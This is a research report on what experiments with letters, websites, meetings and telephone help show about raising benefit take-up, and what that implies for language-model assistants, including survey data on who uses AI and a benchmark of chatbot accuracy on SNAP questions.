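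Replacing an office does not always reduce claims. From the mid-1990s, US states began taking unemployment insurance claims by phone and later online, and most stopped taking them in person. Ebenstein and Stange (2010), in *Does Inconvenience Explain Low Take-Up?*, used the different dates on which states made these changes and found no appreciable effect on take-up in either direction. Claimants estimated that a phone claim took 11 minutes and an in-person claim took 61. Saving 50 minutes may have made little difference because time was seldom the obstacle. Of 3,511 unemployed people in a 2005 survey who had not claimed, 1,899 said they did not think they were eligible, and only 85 said it was too much work. Claimants had also been working recently, and more than half of claims in 2006 came by phone, so the change was easier for them than a move to a website would be for someone who is older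 or disabled.

When a government adds an online application and keeps the other ways to apply, the studies find small gains that depend on who has internet access. In 2009 the Social Security Administration introduced iClaim, a simpler online application for disability insurance. *The Effect of Lower Transaction Costs on Social Security Disability Insurance* (Foote, Grosz and Rennane, 2019) compared counties with better and worse access to high-speed internet before and after the change. An earlier version of the paper reported that applications rose by 1.6% and appeals by 2.8% in counties whose connectivity was one standard deviation above average.

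Agencies can miss the losses if they judge a website by the share of claims that arrive through it. During the office closures that Farid and colleagues studied, the online share rose by eight percentage points, almost entirely because fewer people applied overall. The number of online applications hardly changed. A high share can also hide the work staff still do. In early 2025, a third of people applying online for unemployment benefit in the Czech Republic needed in-person help from employment office staff to finish, according to Eurofound, the EU agency for research on living and working conditions. Eurofound also reports that at least five EU countries and Norway now accept applications for one or more benefits only online.

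### How far do these results apply to language models?

The Virginia estimates are least informative about the task that language models might do best. CommonHelp had plainer wording than the paper form and a tool that suggested programmes, much as a chatbot might. But these features helped people equally whether they lived near the office or far away, so a comparison based on distance cancels out their effect. The 2.0% and the 0.1% measure only the effect of saving people a journey. In a second paper on CommonHelp, *Multiple Program Participation in the Safety Net* (2026), Cholli and Wu looked for gains unrelated to distance, but their method needs too much data to give separate estimates for each age group.

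A person also needs different abilities to use a language model. CommonHelp required people to read and type, whereas someone can talk to a model, or a relative or adviser can use it for them. The Virginia records contain only weak evidence that helpers matter. In better-connected counties where older people more often live with others, the estimated effect for people over 80 was 4.3% per ten miles, but the standard error was 3.5 points, so the effect may well have been zero.

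Every claimant sees the same questions on an online portal, but a language model may give one claimant a correct answer and another a wrong one. Enrolment counts from the 2010s don't measure how often models give wrong answers or how much those answers harm the people who believe them.

Indiana's "automation" is a warning about what happens when a state withdraws human help before the replacement works. It consisted of call centres, scanned documents and task queues, so its failures cannot predict how often newer software will go wrong. States are now making similar choices. *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (Axios, 2026) reports that some are introducing chatbots to answer Medicaid recipients' questions about eligibility, partly to reduce staff workload. Cholli and Wu warn that AI tools could worsen the uneven effects of online applications, but their data end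 years before any state had such a tool.

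## What kinds of help raise benefit take-up?

A language model can tell people which benefits they are entitled to and do some of the work of claiming them. Economists tested both kinds of help before ChatGPT existed, using letters, a website and trained staff. They assigned the help at random, so their results, unlike Cholli and Wu's in Virginia, don't depend on assumptions about travel distance. Practical help raised take-up in all three of the main experiments, while information alone clearly raised it in only one.

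### A meeting and a website in France

In late 2017 the French agency that pays family, housing and income benefits offered low-income job seekers an hour-long meeting with a social worker. Castell, Gurgand and colleagues (2025), in *Take-up of Social Benefits*, sampled 60,000 people who had recently registered as unemployed or whose unemployment benefit was about to run out, and randomly picked half to invite. The agency then rang the invited people up to three times to arrange a meeting. Job seekers rang first for fewer than 10% of the meetings.

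The social worker asked about the person's household, work and income. Software suggested which of 15 benefits to discuss, though the social worker could overrule it. If the person seemed to qualify for one of the agency's own benefits, the social worker could start the application on the spot. Another agency ran the health insurance subsidies, so the social worker could only explain how to apply for those.

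Within six months, 26.7% of the people who weren't invited to a meeting had started to receive a new benefit. The figure was 1.74 percentage points higher among those invited, although only 21.3% of them had a meeting. If the invitation made a difference only through the meeting, the whole increase came from the people who attended, so attending raised a person's chance of getting a new benefit by 1.74 ÷ 0.213, or about 8.2 points. Comparable people without an invitation had a 28.6% chance, so this was a rise of 29%.

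| New benefit within six months | Without a meeting | Effect of attending |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the 15 | 28.6% | +8.2 points (29%) |
| Income benefits | 16.2% | +7.0 points (44%) |
| Family and housing benefits | 12.0% | +2.6 points (21%) |
| Health benefits | 9.0% | +0.8 points (not significant) |

Castell and colleagues argue that the meetings worked mainly by making it easier to apply. About half of the people who attended discussed health benefits, yet take-up of these did not detectably rise. Among the agency's own benefits, the invitation had more effect on those with longer forms. The forms for income benefits averaged around 400 fields, according to J-PAL's *Eliminating Barriers to Job Seekers' Take-Up of Social Benefits in France* (2025), a summary from the research network that two of the economists belong to. The success rate of applications, about 90% without an invitation,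 fell slightly among those invited, whereas better information should have raised it by reducing hopeless applications.

Each of these clues has a weakness. The estimate for health benefits is so imprecise that the true effect could be a 32% rise, more than the estimated rise for family benefits. The comparison of forms covers only seven benefits or groups of benefits.

The researchers had tested information by itself a year earlier. They emailed 20,000 similar job seekers a link to a government website that calculated which of the 15 benefits they could get and how much each would pay. Another 20,000 received no email. About 18% of the first group completed a calculation straight away, and most of them were eligible for at least one benefit. Eight months later, 49.4% of the people who weren't emailed were receiving a benefit. The share was 0.29 percentage points higher among those who were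 emailed, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The experiments do not clearly show that the meeting worked better than the website. For the website experiment, the researchers could count only the people receiving a benefit at the end, many of whom had been receiving it all along. On that measure, the invitation to a meeting added only 0.68 points. The website's effect could plausibly be anywhere from about −1.0 to 1.5 points, and Castell and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out equal effects. The evidence that the meeting helped is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the website did not.

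### The people who stayed away

Almost four in five people invited to a meeting never had one. Castell and colleagues estimate that these people would have gained more from a meeting than those who attended did. They inferred this from how take-up rises with attendance, because it can't be observed directly.

Suppose 10 of 100 people in one group attend a meeting, and 40 of 100 attend in an otherwise similar group. The 10 are the keenest, so the 40 include 30 people like those who stayed at home in the first group. If everyone gains equally from a meeting, the second group should produce four times as many extra claims. If it produces more than that, the reluctant people must be gaining more than the keen ones.

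The researchers applied this reasoning to the whole sample. They predicted each person's chance of attending, p, from the type of invitation and from characteristics such as age, sex and previous pay. In simplified form, they then fitted:

chance of a new income benefit = a × p + b × p² + other terms

The gain for someone who only just decides to attend is a + 2bp, adjusted for that person's characteristics, where p is the share of people who attend. If b is above zero, the gain grows as attendance spreads to more reluctant people. The estimate of b was 0.22, so the gain is about 13 points larger where 40% attend than where 10% do. By this method, a meeting would raise the chance of receiving a new income benefit by 18.9 points among people who stayed away, compared with 12.5 among those who came. The paper also compares 19 points with 7, but the 7 comes from a different method, so that comparison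 exaggerates the gap.

A likely reason is that people who find it hard to apply also find it hard to get to a meeting about applying. For example, job seekers whom the agency already knew were more likely to attend, and the invitation had less effect on them. But b is only weakly significant, and the pattern does not appear for family or health benefits. The figure for those who stayed away is also partly extrapolation, because few people had a predicted chance of attending much above 50%.

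The invitation raised attendance more among people with low previous pay, so those with the most to gain were not necessarily the poorest. J-PAL reports that poorer people were less likely to attend, but the paper doesn't support that.

Making the help more convenient had little effect on attendance. Castell and colleagues report in their appendix that 22.2% of people whose letter offered a choice between a phone call and a face-to-face meeting had a meeting, compared with 20.6% of those whose letter offered only a face-to-face meeting. The agency offered phone calls to some people in both groups, which probably narrowed the difference. Some letters also came with a leaflet about the benefits or about the right to claim them without shame. Attendance was about one percentage point lower with either leaflet.

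### A letter and a phone call in Pennsylvania

*Take-Up and Targeting* (Finkelstein and Notowidigdo, 2019) compared a letter alone with the same letter plus telephone help among about 30,000 Pennsylvanians aged 60 and over. They were not receiving SNAP but probably qualified for it because they received Medicaid.

One group received nothing. The head of the state's human services department wrote to the second group that they might qualify, that older recipients got an average of $119 a month, and that they could call the department to apply. Anyone who had not called after eight weeks was due to get a reminder postcard. The third group received almost identical mail, but with the phone number of Benefits Data Trust, a nonprofit. Its staff asked callers questions, filled in the application, advised on documents, submitted everything and handled the state's follow-up queries. Callers who went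 on to apply spent an average of 47 minutes on the phone.

| Within about nine months of the letter | No letter | Letter alone | Letter plus telephone help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called the number | – | 29% | 30% |
| Applied for SNAP | 8% | 15% | 24% |
| Enrolled in SNAP | 6% | 11% | 18% |
| Average monthly benefit of those who enrolled | $146 | $115 | $101 |
| Share of those enrolled who got the $16 minimum | 19% | 31% | 37% |

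Almost equal shares of the two groups called, so the difference in enrolment came from the help rather than the promise of it. Among callers, 23% enrolled after the letter alone and 45% with help. The state approved roughly three-quarters of applications in every group, which suggests that staff raised enrolment mainly by getting more people to apply. They may also have helped some applications succeed that would otherwise have failed, while encouraging other people with weak claims to apply. About 90% of the increase in enrolment remained after 23 months.

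The letter alone cost about $1 per person, or roughly $20 for each additional person enrolled. The letter with telephone help cost about $7 per person, or roughly $60 for each additional person enrolled. For a government that already sends letters, the relevant figure is the cost of adding the telephone help. That was another $6 per person and enrolled about seven more people in every hundred, so each additional enrollee cost around $85, still far less than the roughly $1,300 a year that a new enrollee received. The postcard was also worth its 35 cents, since enrolment was 11% with it and 9% without it.

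The people who enrolled because of the mailings were less needy than those who enrolled unprompted. SNAP pays less to people with higher incomes, and 44% of these enrollees received only the minimum benefit. On average they also had fewer chronic illnesses, and they were more likely to be white and to speak English as their main language. They still had low incomes, since everyone in the sample was on Medicaid.

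The 70% who never called were worse off. Their healthcare had cost an average of $13,656 in the previous year, compared with $7,316 for the callers, and their predicted SNAP benefits were slightly higher. As in France, the help seems not to have reached many of the people with more to gain.

### When information is enough

The letter nearly doubled SNAP enrolment, while the French website had no detectable effect. *The Role of Application Assistance and Information in College Decisions* (Bettinger, Long and colleagues, 2012) reports a US experiment, run with the tax preparation company H&R Block, that encouraged students from low-income families to apply for student aid and go to college. Like the French website, information about aid and nearby colleges had no detectable effect. Adding help with a streamlined application raised college enrolment by eight percentage points, or about 25%,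 according to Finkelstein and Notowidigdo's summary.

Two experiments with the Earned Income Tax Credit, which tops up the incomes of low-paid workers in the United States, suggest why information raises take-up in some cases and not others. Bhargava and Manoli found that letters raised claims by 22 percentage points among low-income people who filed tax returns. Linos and colleagues (2020) found that similar messages had no effect on people filing for the first time. Existing filers had probably done most of the paperwork already, so they had only a small step left. A French job seeker, by contrast, might still have had hundreds of fields to fill in after finishing the online calculation.

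SNAP seems to fit this explanation poorly because its application is long. But besides information, the Pennsylvania letter gave the number of an office that could take an application, and Finkelstein and Notowidigdo accept that this alone may have made applying easier. SNAP was also new to almost everyone in their sample: fewer than 3% had applied for or received it in the previous ten years. In the French meeting experiment, by contrast, nearly half of the job seekers were already receiving at least one of the 15 benefits when it began. They knew the system, and their high success rate suggests that they judged their own eligibility fairly well.

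Removing the application may work better than either kind of help. Kleinman (2024) compared several simplified ways to enrol in SNAP and found that automatic enrolment raised take-up the most.

### Do burdens keep out the right people?

Some economists defend some hassle in benefit applications. A government cannot easily see how much each person needs help, and a tedious application might screen out people with little to gain. Behavioural economists reply that poverty uses up the attention that paperwork demands, so hassle deters the people who need the money most. Kleinman (2026) writes that empirical research has not resolved the question.

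The best evidence that application burdens screen out less needy people comes from Indonesia. *Self-Targeting* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2016) compared villages where households had to travel to a registration site and take an asset test with villages where the government screened households automatically from survey data. Recipients were poorer where people had to apply. The Pennsylvania results also support this view, since lowering the burden there brought in less needy people. The French results support it more weakly. Castell and colleagues estimate that claimants brought in by the meetings received about €91 a month less than other new claimants, who got €158, but the margin of error is wide enough to include no difference.

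*Who Is Screened Out?* (Deshpande and Li, 2019) estimates that Social Security office closures reduced the number of disability benefit recipients in the surrounding areas by 16% (13% in an earlier version of the study), but reduced applications by only 10%. Because the number of recipients fell by more than the number of applications, the people who gave up were more likely than average to have qualified. Castell and colleagues cite similar findings that the costs of applying for old-age pensions in India screened out the most vulnerable women, and that take-up of a Dutch healthcare allowance was very low among people with the lowest incomes. *Fewer Burdens but Greater Inequality* (Herd and Moynihan, 2023) adds that burdens fall unevenly because they often target marginalised groups.

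These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies cover different people. In Pennsylvania, the additional enrollees were less needy than the people who enrolled unprompted, and the people who never called were needier than the callers. Many people in greater need therefore remained outside the programme, even though the first comparison alone would suggest that burdens are good at screening out less needy people. In Wu and Meyer's results from Indiana, hassle similarly deterred better-off applicants but pushed needier people off benefits they already had.

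The kind of burden probably matters as well. Whether someone travels to a registration site depends mostly on whether they want the money enough to go. To complete a long form, they must also be able to read it, find their papers and concentrate, which is harder for people who are ill or had poor schooling. The Indonesian result therefore does little to justify a 400-field form.

The defence also depends on people knowing what they are giving up. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo valued the five hours an application was thought to take at about $75. Someone who qualified for more than the minimum could expect about $4,800 over three years, after allowing for the risk of rejection. A person who knew this would stay away only if they disliked applying so much that avoiding it was worth another $4,700. Otherwise, those who stayed away must have thought their chance of success was below 2%, or never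 have heard of the programme. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo think that people underestimate what they would get, and that needier people underestimate it more. If they are right, a burden partly selects people who have judged their chances correctly, and many of the people it deters would gain a great deal.

### What the experiments predict for a language model

A chatbot that only explains eligibility is most like the French website, so it should raise take-up little among people who already know the benefit system and still face a long form. It could do more, as the Pennsylvania letter did, where people have never heard of a benefit and the next step is easy. But the letter went to people who hadn't asked for it. A pensioner who has never thought of applying for SNAP has no reason to ask a chatbot about it, so someone would have to contact her first.

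A tool that completes the application is closer to the telephone help, which roughly doubled the share of callers who enrolled. It should make the most difference on long forms. The gains may also depend on how much of the claim process the tool can handle. Benefits Data Trust submitted applications and dealt with the state afterwards. A tool that drafts the application well but leaves the claimant to find the right office and send the papers partly resembles the social workers who explained health benefits but could not file the claim. According to Cholli and Wu, half of US benefit recipients take part in two or more programmes, so a tool that reuses one set of answers across several forms might help more than a trial of SNAP alone could measure.

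Both comparisons are loose. A chatbot can answer follow-up questions, which the French website could not. Interviews with participants in the French meetings suggest that talking to a person helped them concentrate and got their questions answered, but the experiment cannot separate these effects from the effect of help with the form. A chatbot might answer questions without holding anyone's attention for an hour. The helpers were also trained staff, and some had access to the agency's systems. A model that gives wrong answers could produce more applications without producing more awards. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo calculate that SNAP outreach with that result would not be worth its cost to the state.

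Technology can also raise take-up through people who help claimants apply. Kopczuk and Pop-Eleches (2007) found that electronic tax filing increased claims of the Earned Income Tax Credit because it brought in more tax preparers, whom poorer people paid to claim the credit for them. This is a reason to test language models with advisers as well as claimants.

In both France and Pennsylvania, fewer than a third of the people offered help accepted it, even though the French agency followed its letters with phone calls and the Pennsylvania letters came with reminder postcards. A tool that people have to find for themselves will probably reach fewer. Most of the extra cost of the telephone help was staff time, so if a model could take over part of each 47-minute call, an organisation could afford to ring the people who ignored its letters. The Pennsylvania experiment did not measure how many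 of the other 70% would have accepted help if someone had rung, because Benefits Data Trust's staff waited for people to call.

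## Who uses language models for official paperwork?

The people who struggle most with official forms tend to be the least likely to use AI. About half of American adults use chatbots at all, but fewer than a quarter of those aged 65 and over do, and poorer people use them less than richer people. These figures cover every kind of AI use. There is less evidence about official paperwork, but one large study of consumer complaints found slightly more AI-written text in areas with fewer graduates.

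### Age, income and education

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, found that 49% use a chatbot at all and about a quarter use one daily. In the European Union, a 2025 survey found that 33% of people aged 16 to 74 had used a generative AI tool in the previous three months (Eurostat, *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals*, 2026). National statistics offices questioned around 330,000 people for the EU survey, in person, by phone or online (Our World in Data, 2026).

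| Survey question | Highest use | Lowest use | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, ever use a chatbot, by age | 66% (18–29) | 23% (65 and over) | 2.9 |
| US, ever use a chatbot, by family income | 66% (upper) | 41% (lower) | 1.6 |
| EU, used generative AI in the last three months, by age | 64% (16–24) | 7% (65–74) | 9.1 |
| EU, used generative AI in the last three months, by education | 49% (high) | 22% (low) | 2.2 |

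The figure for lower-income Americans probably overstates use among people who claim benefits. Pew's lower-income tier includes a family of three on $50,000 a year, well above SNAP's basic income limit. Also, all but 189 respondents answered online, although Pew weighted the results to match how often Americans use the internet.

Teenagers push up the EU figure for people with little education. The survey records the highest level of schooling a person has completed, so a 17-year-old who is still at school counts as having little. In Latvia, 42% of the least educated group used generative AI, compared with 33% of the whole population (Watanabe, 2026, *Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's*). Use among older people who left school early is probably well below 22%. The pattern by income is similar but has exceptions. Euronews (2026) reports that people in the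 richest households used AI most in 22 EU countries, while those in the poorest did in Belgium and Slovakia.

The education gap in generative AI use may still be smaller than the gap in internet use was at a similar stage of adoption. Watanabe compared generative AI use in 16 European countries in 2025 with internet use in the year when a similar share of the population was online. In Spain, 38% of people used generative AI in 2025, including 51% of the highly educated and 20% of the least educated. In 2003, when 37% of Spaniards used the internet, the figures were 71% and 15%. Across the 16 countries, the median gap was 29 percentage points for generative AI and 56 for the internet.

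One likely reason is that most people already had a phone and a connection by 2025, while many new internet users in 2003 had to buy a computer first. But the comparison leaves out most countries where the internet spread early, including Germany and France. People are also better educated than they were twenty years ago. Watanabe could match only seven or eight countries in ways that took this into account, and in those the AI gap was just 10 or 11 points smaller than the internet gap.

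### Disability and language

Pew's breakdown does not cover disability. The American Foundation for the Blind surveyed disabled and non-disabled Americans about AI, but its disabled respondents all already used AI at least occasionally, so the results can't show how many disabled people use it. Disabled respondents had more experience with AI that describes images, a tool that might help a blind person deal with a printed letter. Non-disabled respondents were slightly more likely to have used AI for notes or writing.

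The evidence on language is just as patchy. Pew interviewed people in English and Spanish, and 49% of Hispanic adults used chatbots, the same share as in the whole population. Asian adults had the highest rate, 70%, but that estimate represents only those who speak English, so it can't show whether someone who speaks only Vietnamese turns to a chatbot when they can't read a state's SNAP website. Language need not be a barrier to using a chatbot. Google's study of how people use its models, *Google’s AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026), found that English accounts for only about a third of conversations with them worldwide.

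### Why people stay away

Most people who don't use AI say they don't need it or aren't interested in it. In the EU, 64% of non-users gave lack of need as their main reason, while 14% did not know how to use the tools and 7% had concerns about privacy or security. In the United States, six in ten non-users gave lack of interest as a major reason, and fewer than a third gave not knowing how to use AI. About seven in ten thought they were unlikely to start within a year. Free lessons alone would probably persuade only a minority of non-users to start.

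However, these questions were about AI in general, and someone who sees no need for a chatbot may feel differently when a PIP2 form arrives. Others have never had the chance to decide because they had heard nothing at all about chatbots. This was true of 30% of Americans aged 65 and over, 20% of those on lower incomes and 4% of those on upper incomes.

People can also read a language model's answer without choosing to use a chatbot. For example, someone who types a question about SNAP into a search engine may see an AI summary above the results. Gottfried and colleagues found that six in ten American adults read these summaries, which is more than use chatbots. But people aged 65 and over are much less likely to read them too.

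Asking a question and drafting a claim may also require different levels of skill. Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,906 Italian-speaking adults for *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides*. Among those who used AI, training in it was the main predictor of using it to create content or learn, but did not predict more passive uses such as looking up information. If this holds for benefits, an untrained claimant might ask a chatbot about eligibility but not think to use it to draft the claim. The training may not be the cause, though, since people who already want to do more with AI are more likely to seek training.

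### What people ask about government

Google has published figures on how people use Gemini for civic tasks. Armstrong (2026), in *4 ways Gemini makes administrative chores quick and easy*, a post on Google's blog, divides this use as follows:

- licences, fines, fees and taxes: 40.1%
- civic obligations and participation, such as jury duty and voting: 26%
- government services, such as finding the right agency or public record: 16.5%
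- social services, including eligibility for disability benefits and public assistance: 15.4%
- travel and other civic tasks: 2%

The post describes these figures as shares of the people who use Gemini for such tasks, but its footnote says that the data come from prompts. Someone who asks ten questions about a disability claim would then count ten times, so the figures don't show that 15% of these users asked about benefits.

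The underlying study by Iscenko and colleagues covers about 14.7 million interactions over two weeks in April 2026. Software removed identifying details, summarised the conversations, grouped similar ones and matched each group to a category in the American Time Use Survey, in which people record how they spend a day. Government services and civic obligations made up almost twenty times as large a share of Americans' non-work conversations as of their waking time outside work. This suggests that people find AI particularly useful for bureaucracy, or find bureaucracy particularly confusing. Such questions may still be rare, because Americans spend very little of their time on these tasks.

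Google also emphasises that about half of the government-related conversations take place outside office hours, when a claimant could not have rung an official. The other half fall between nine and five on weekdays, which is only about 36% of the waking time of someone who is awake for 16 hours a day, so people ask more of these questions per hour while offices are open.

Google's data give some indication of who uses its AI most at work. The median American worker in the occupations studied earns about $62,000, but weighting each occupation by its use of Gemini raises the median to about $83,000. The data leave out everyone who doesn't use Google's AI, and they don't show whether the answers helped. People who use AI at home to ask about benefits may be quite different.

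In the UK, the legal charity JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab surveyed more than 3,200 people around the end of 2025. Artificial Lawyer's *1/4 of Young People Use AI For Their Legal Needs* (2026) reports that 26% of people aged 18 to 24 had turned to AI when they had a legal problem, compared with 10% of those aged 55 to 64. Common uses were explaining jargon, checking a lawyer's advice, and drafting complaints and emails. People claiming Personal Independence Payment (PIP) need similar help.

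### AI-written text in consumer complaints

People may forget that they used AI, or prefer not to admit it. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by looking for signs of AI in the writing itself. It analyses 687,241 complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US agency that handles complaints about banks and other financial companies.

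Their method relies on the fact that language models use some words more often than people do. The researchers learned the human pattern from text written before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and the AI pattern from text that they generated with a model. In simplified form, for any one word:

share of sentences containing the word = (1 − α) × share in human text + α × share in AI text

α is the proportion of sentences that AI wrote or substantially changed. If a word appears in 1% of human sentences, 11% of AI sentences and 3% of the sentences in new complaints, then α is 20%. The full method uses many words at once and finds the α that best fits the whole collection. It estimates how much AI text a large set of complaints contains, but does not identify which complaints AI helped to write.

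Liang and colleagues checked the method on mixtures of human and AI text with known AI shares. It estimated 1.8% when the true share was zero, 17.1% when it was 15%, and 26.5% when it was 25%. For the real complaints, the estimate rose from a false-positive level of 1.5% before ChatGPT to 15.3% in August 2023 and 17.7% in August 2024. Judging by these tests, the last figure should be nearer 16%. But the researchers consider their estimate a lower bound, because the method misses AI text that people have heavily edited and text from models that imitate human writing well. Growth may also have appeared slower in 2024 only because AI text became harder to detect.

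The researchers then divided areas by whether the share of adults with a bachelor's degree was above or below the state median. By the third quarter of 2024, the estimate was 19.9% in areas with fewer graduates and 17.4% in areas with more. The gap was wider within highly urbanised areas (21.4% against 17.8%). Liang and colleagues suggest that language models may serve as "equalizing tools" for consumers. However, the estimate was higher in highly urbanised areas (18.2%) than elsewhere (10.9%), which fits the older digital divide better.

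### Do the complaints contradict the surveys?

The complaint data and the surveys can both be accurate because they measure different things. Liang and colleagues compared areas rather than individuals, so the people using AI to complain in an area with few graduates may still be graduates. The text alone also can't be used to tell who used the tool, which might have been a relative, an adviser or a company paid to send complaints for customers.

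The surveys measure the share of all adults who use AI, while the complaint data cover only people who complained. If one area produced 500 complaints, 87 of them written with AI's help, and another area of the same size with fewer graduates produced 300, 60 of them with AI's help, the AI share would be higher in the second area (20% against 17.4%), even though fewer people there used AI. This could happen if people who find writing difficult rarely complain without help. AI would then be helping some of them to complain, but most people in the second area would still not be using it.

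Editing could also explain the difference. If graduates rewrite more of a model's output, the method would miss more of their AI text. The gap between the two kinds of area is only 2.5 points, so a modest difference in editing might be enough to produce it.

The simplest explanation may be that people use AI for the tasks they find hard. A graduate who uses a chatbot all day at work may have no trouble writing to a bank, while someone who rarely uses one may turn to it for that letter. If so, surveys of general use understate how much less educated people use AI for official writing. The complaints offer some support for this idea but can't confirm it, and they provide little evidence about benefit claims, which require more documents and personal details than a complaint about a bank.

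### What SNAP applicants hoped for and feared

In interviews with Jo and colleagues, ten SNAP applicants described what they would want from AI and what would put them off. The researchers found them through a Reddit forum about food stamps, so all of them already knew how to ask strangers online for advice.

The applicants mainly hoped to avoid waiting and guesswork. They described spending hours in phone queues and waiting days or weeks for email replies. They wanted to ask which document would count as proof and how Medicaid might affect their SNAP benefits. One wanted a consistent answer on whether a loan from a relative counts as income. People who had received vague refusals had been reapplying without knowing what to fix, and hoped a chatbot could find the problem and help with an appeal.

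Some applicants wanted an advocate as well as an explanation. One man had no lease to prove his housing costs, and an official had suggested another way to prove them. Another applicant imagined a chatbot giving similar help by pointing out which expenses to deduct from income. A chatbot that only answers questions would not give this kind of help, because applicants would have to know what to ask.

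The chatbot gave applicants the new burden of deciding whether to believe its answers. One would have looked for the official website and rung the SNAP office to double-check, which would mean joining the phone queue again. Another worried that a model might not know about recent rule changes. Five of the ten accepted the answers without checking, even though the researchers had programmed the chatbot to admit uncertainty and had stressed the risk of errors. Applicants who don't check may act on a mistake, but checking everything uses up much of the time the chatbot saves. People with less education than these applicants would probably find checking harder.

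The applicants also worried about their data. One would not have given the chatbot a case number, despite regularly emailing the same information to officials. Others wanted to know who would receive their details and how the system would protect that information. The applicants disagreed about whom to trust. One preferred a tool run by a university or local food bank to one run by the government, while another felt safer with an official web address. A government that offered only one tool, under its own name, might therefore put off some of the people it wanted to help.

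Several fears were about AI that would judge claims rather than help people make them. One applicant thought it might reject more people than an official would. Another expected it to be more neutral, because an official had wrongly recorded that they earned tens of thousands of dollars. Claimants may not distinguish between these two uses of AI, so distrust of AI that judges claims could keep them from trying AI that helps them apply.

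### How better help can still widen the gap

A tool can help disadvantaged people more than others and still leave them further behind if too few of them use it. In an invented example, group A starts with higher take-up of a benefit than group B and is more likely to use a new tool, but the tool helps each user in B more.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Take-up before the tool | 70% | 40% |
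| Share of the group who use it | 50% | 15% |
| Increase in take-up among users | 10 points | 20 points |
| Increase across the whole group | 5 points | 3 points |
| Take-up after the tool | 75% | 43% |

Each group's overall increase is the share of its members who use the tool multiplied by the gain among users. This is 0.5 × 10 = 5 points for A and 0.15 × 20 = 3 points for B, so the gap grows from 30 points to 32.

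To keep the gap at 30 points, B would also have to gain 5 points, which requires 25% of the group to use the tool (5 ÷ 20). If more than 25% use it, the gap narrows. Even if everyone in B used the tool, take-up would reach only 60%, still 15 points behind A.

A tool narrows the gap between two groups only if the group that uses it less gains enough more per user to outweigh its lower use. If people used AI for benefit claims in the same proportions as they use it for everything else, a tool in the EU would have to help the least educated users at least 2.2 times as much as the most educated to avoid widening the gap. In the United States, it would have to help users aged 65 and over at least 2.9 times as much as those under 30.

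The example assumes that new users in B would gain as much as existing ones. They might gain more, as the French researchers estimated for job seekers who stayed away from meetings, or less, if they can't read well enough to check a draft. The example also assumes that everyone in a group gets equally good answers, though some people may pay for a more accurate model. People in B do not have to use the tool themselves. If caseworkers used it for another 10% of the group, and those clients benefited as much as people who use it alone, B would reach the 25% needed to stop the gap from growing.

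## How reliable are chatbots' answers about benefits?

The best chatbots now get most points about SNAP right, but they still make too many mistakes to rely on without checking. In October 2026 the leading model met 77% of the criteria in a test of realistic SNAP questions. Models do far better when they can ask follow-up questions. The UK government reports 90% accuracy for its chatbot, but it uses a different measure and mostly easier questions.

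### A test with 459 SNAP scenarios

*Public Benefits Bench* (2026) tests whether an ordinary chatbot could be someone's first source of help with SNAP. Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, built its 459 scenarios, which cover all 50 states, Guam and the US Virgin Islands. The scenarios range from checking eligibility before applying to dealing with a fraud investigation. Each has an opening question, facts about the person's circumstances and a marking guide that SNAP policy experts validated. A guide contains six or seven criteria on average, and a model's score is the share of all criteria that its answers meet.

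Each test involves up to three AI models. The model under test answers the question, GPT-5.5 plays the SNAP client, and Claude Opus 4.7 marks the answer against the guide. In June 2026 Vals AI published results for 12 models on 230 randomly chosen scenarios. It tested each model with and without web search, and with and without the chance to hold a conversation.

| Average score of 12 models | Single reply | Follow-up conversation |
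|---|---|---|
| No web search | 28.2% | 52.7% |
| Web search | 32.7% | 58.4% |

With both aids, Claude Opus 4.8 did best (68.1%) and Grok 4.1 Fast did worst (44.8%). Vals AI has since tested newer models, but only with both aids. In its ranking of October 12, 2026, Claude Opus 5 led with 76.93%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 74.90%. The top score had risen by almost nine points in four months, but newer versions do not always score higher. GPT-6 Sol scored 56.6%, ten points below GPT-5.6 Sol, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored six points below Opus 5.

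### What a score of 77% means

A score of 77% does not mean that 77% of people would get a correct answer. If an answer were judged on six criteria and had a 77% chance of meeting each one independently, about one answer in five would meet all six. But an answer can miss a criterion without doing harm.

For example, in one conversation that Vals AI published, the client asked how long leftover SNAP money stays on a Missouri payment card after eligibility ends. The model explained that states must remove unused money after 274 days, and can count from either the card's last use or the date of each deposit. It could not find out which method Missouri uses, partly because the state keeps its policy memos behind a password, so it advised the client to assume the stricter rule and spend each deposit within nine months. According to the scenario's notes, Missouri does use the stricter rule, so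 a client who followed this advice would have lost nothing. The answer met three of its five criteria.

An answer that confidently gave the wrong rule might also have scored 60%. Vals AI plans to classify questions by how much is at stake, which would help separate the two.

Vals AI concludes that general-purpose models are not yet a reliable source of information about SNAP. But it did not ask officials or charity staff the same questions, so the study can't show how much worse a chatbot is than the help it would replace. Vals AI also points out that people routinely wait more than an hour to reach state offices by phone. People who give up waiting may act on a guess, and a chatbot that meets three-quarters of the criteria could well be better than guessing.

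The marking also adds some error. Vals AI compared its AI judge with SNAP experts on 124 criteria, and they agreed on 80.6%. When they disagreed, the judge was usually stricter, failing 15 criteria that the experts passed and passing 7 that they failed. If the judge was equally strict throughout, experts would have given scores about six points higher.

The judge and four of the top five models in the October ranking are Claude models, so the judge might favour answers written in a familiar style. Judges from OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with the experts almost as often as the Claude judge did, but that comparison used only 20 answers, all from GPT-5.5, so it could not show whether the judge favours Claude.

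Small differences in the ranking mean little. If a model's score on a single scenario typically differs from its average by 25 to 30 points, its average over 230 scenarios has a margin of error of three or four points. Opus 5's two-point lead over Fable 5.1 could easily be due to chance.

### Why follow-up questions help more than searching

Letting models hold a conversation raised their average score by 24.5 points, while web search alone raised it by 4.5, because many answers depend on facts about the person that no website contains.

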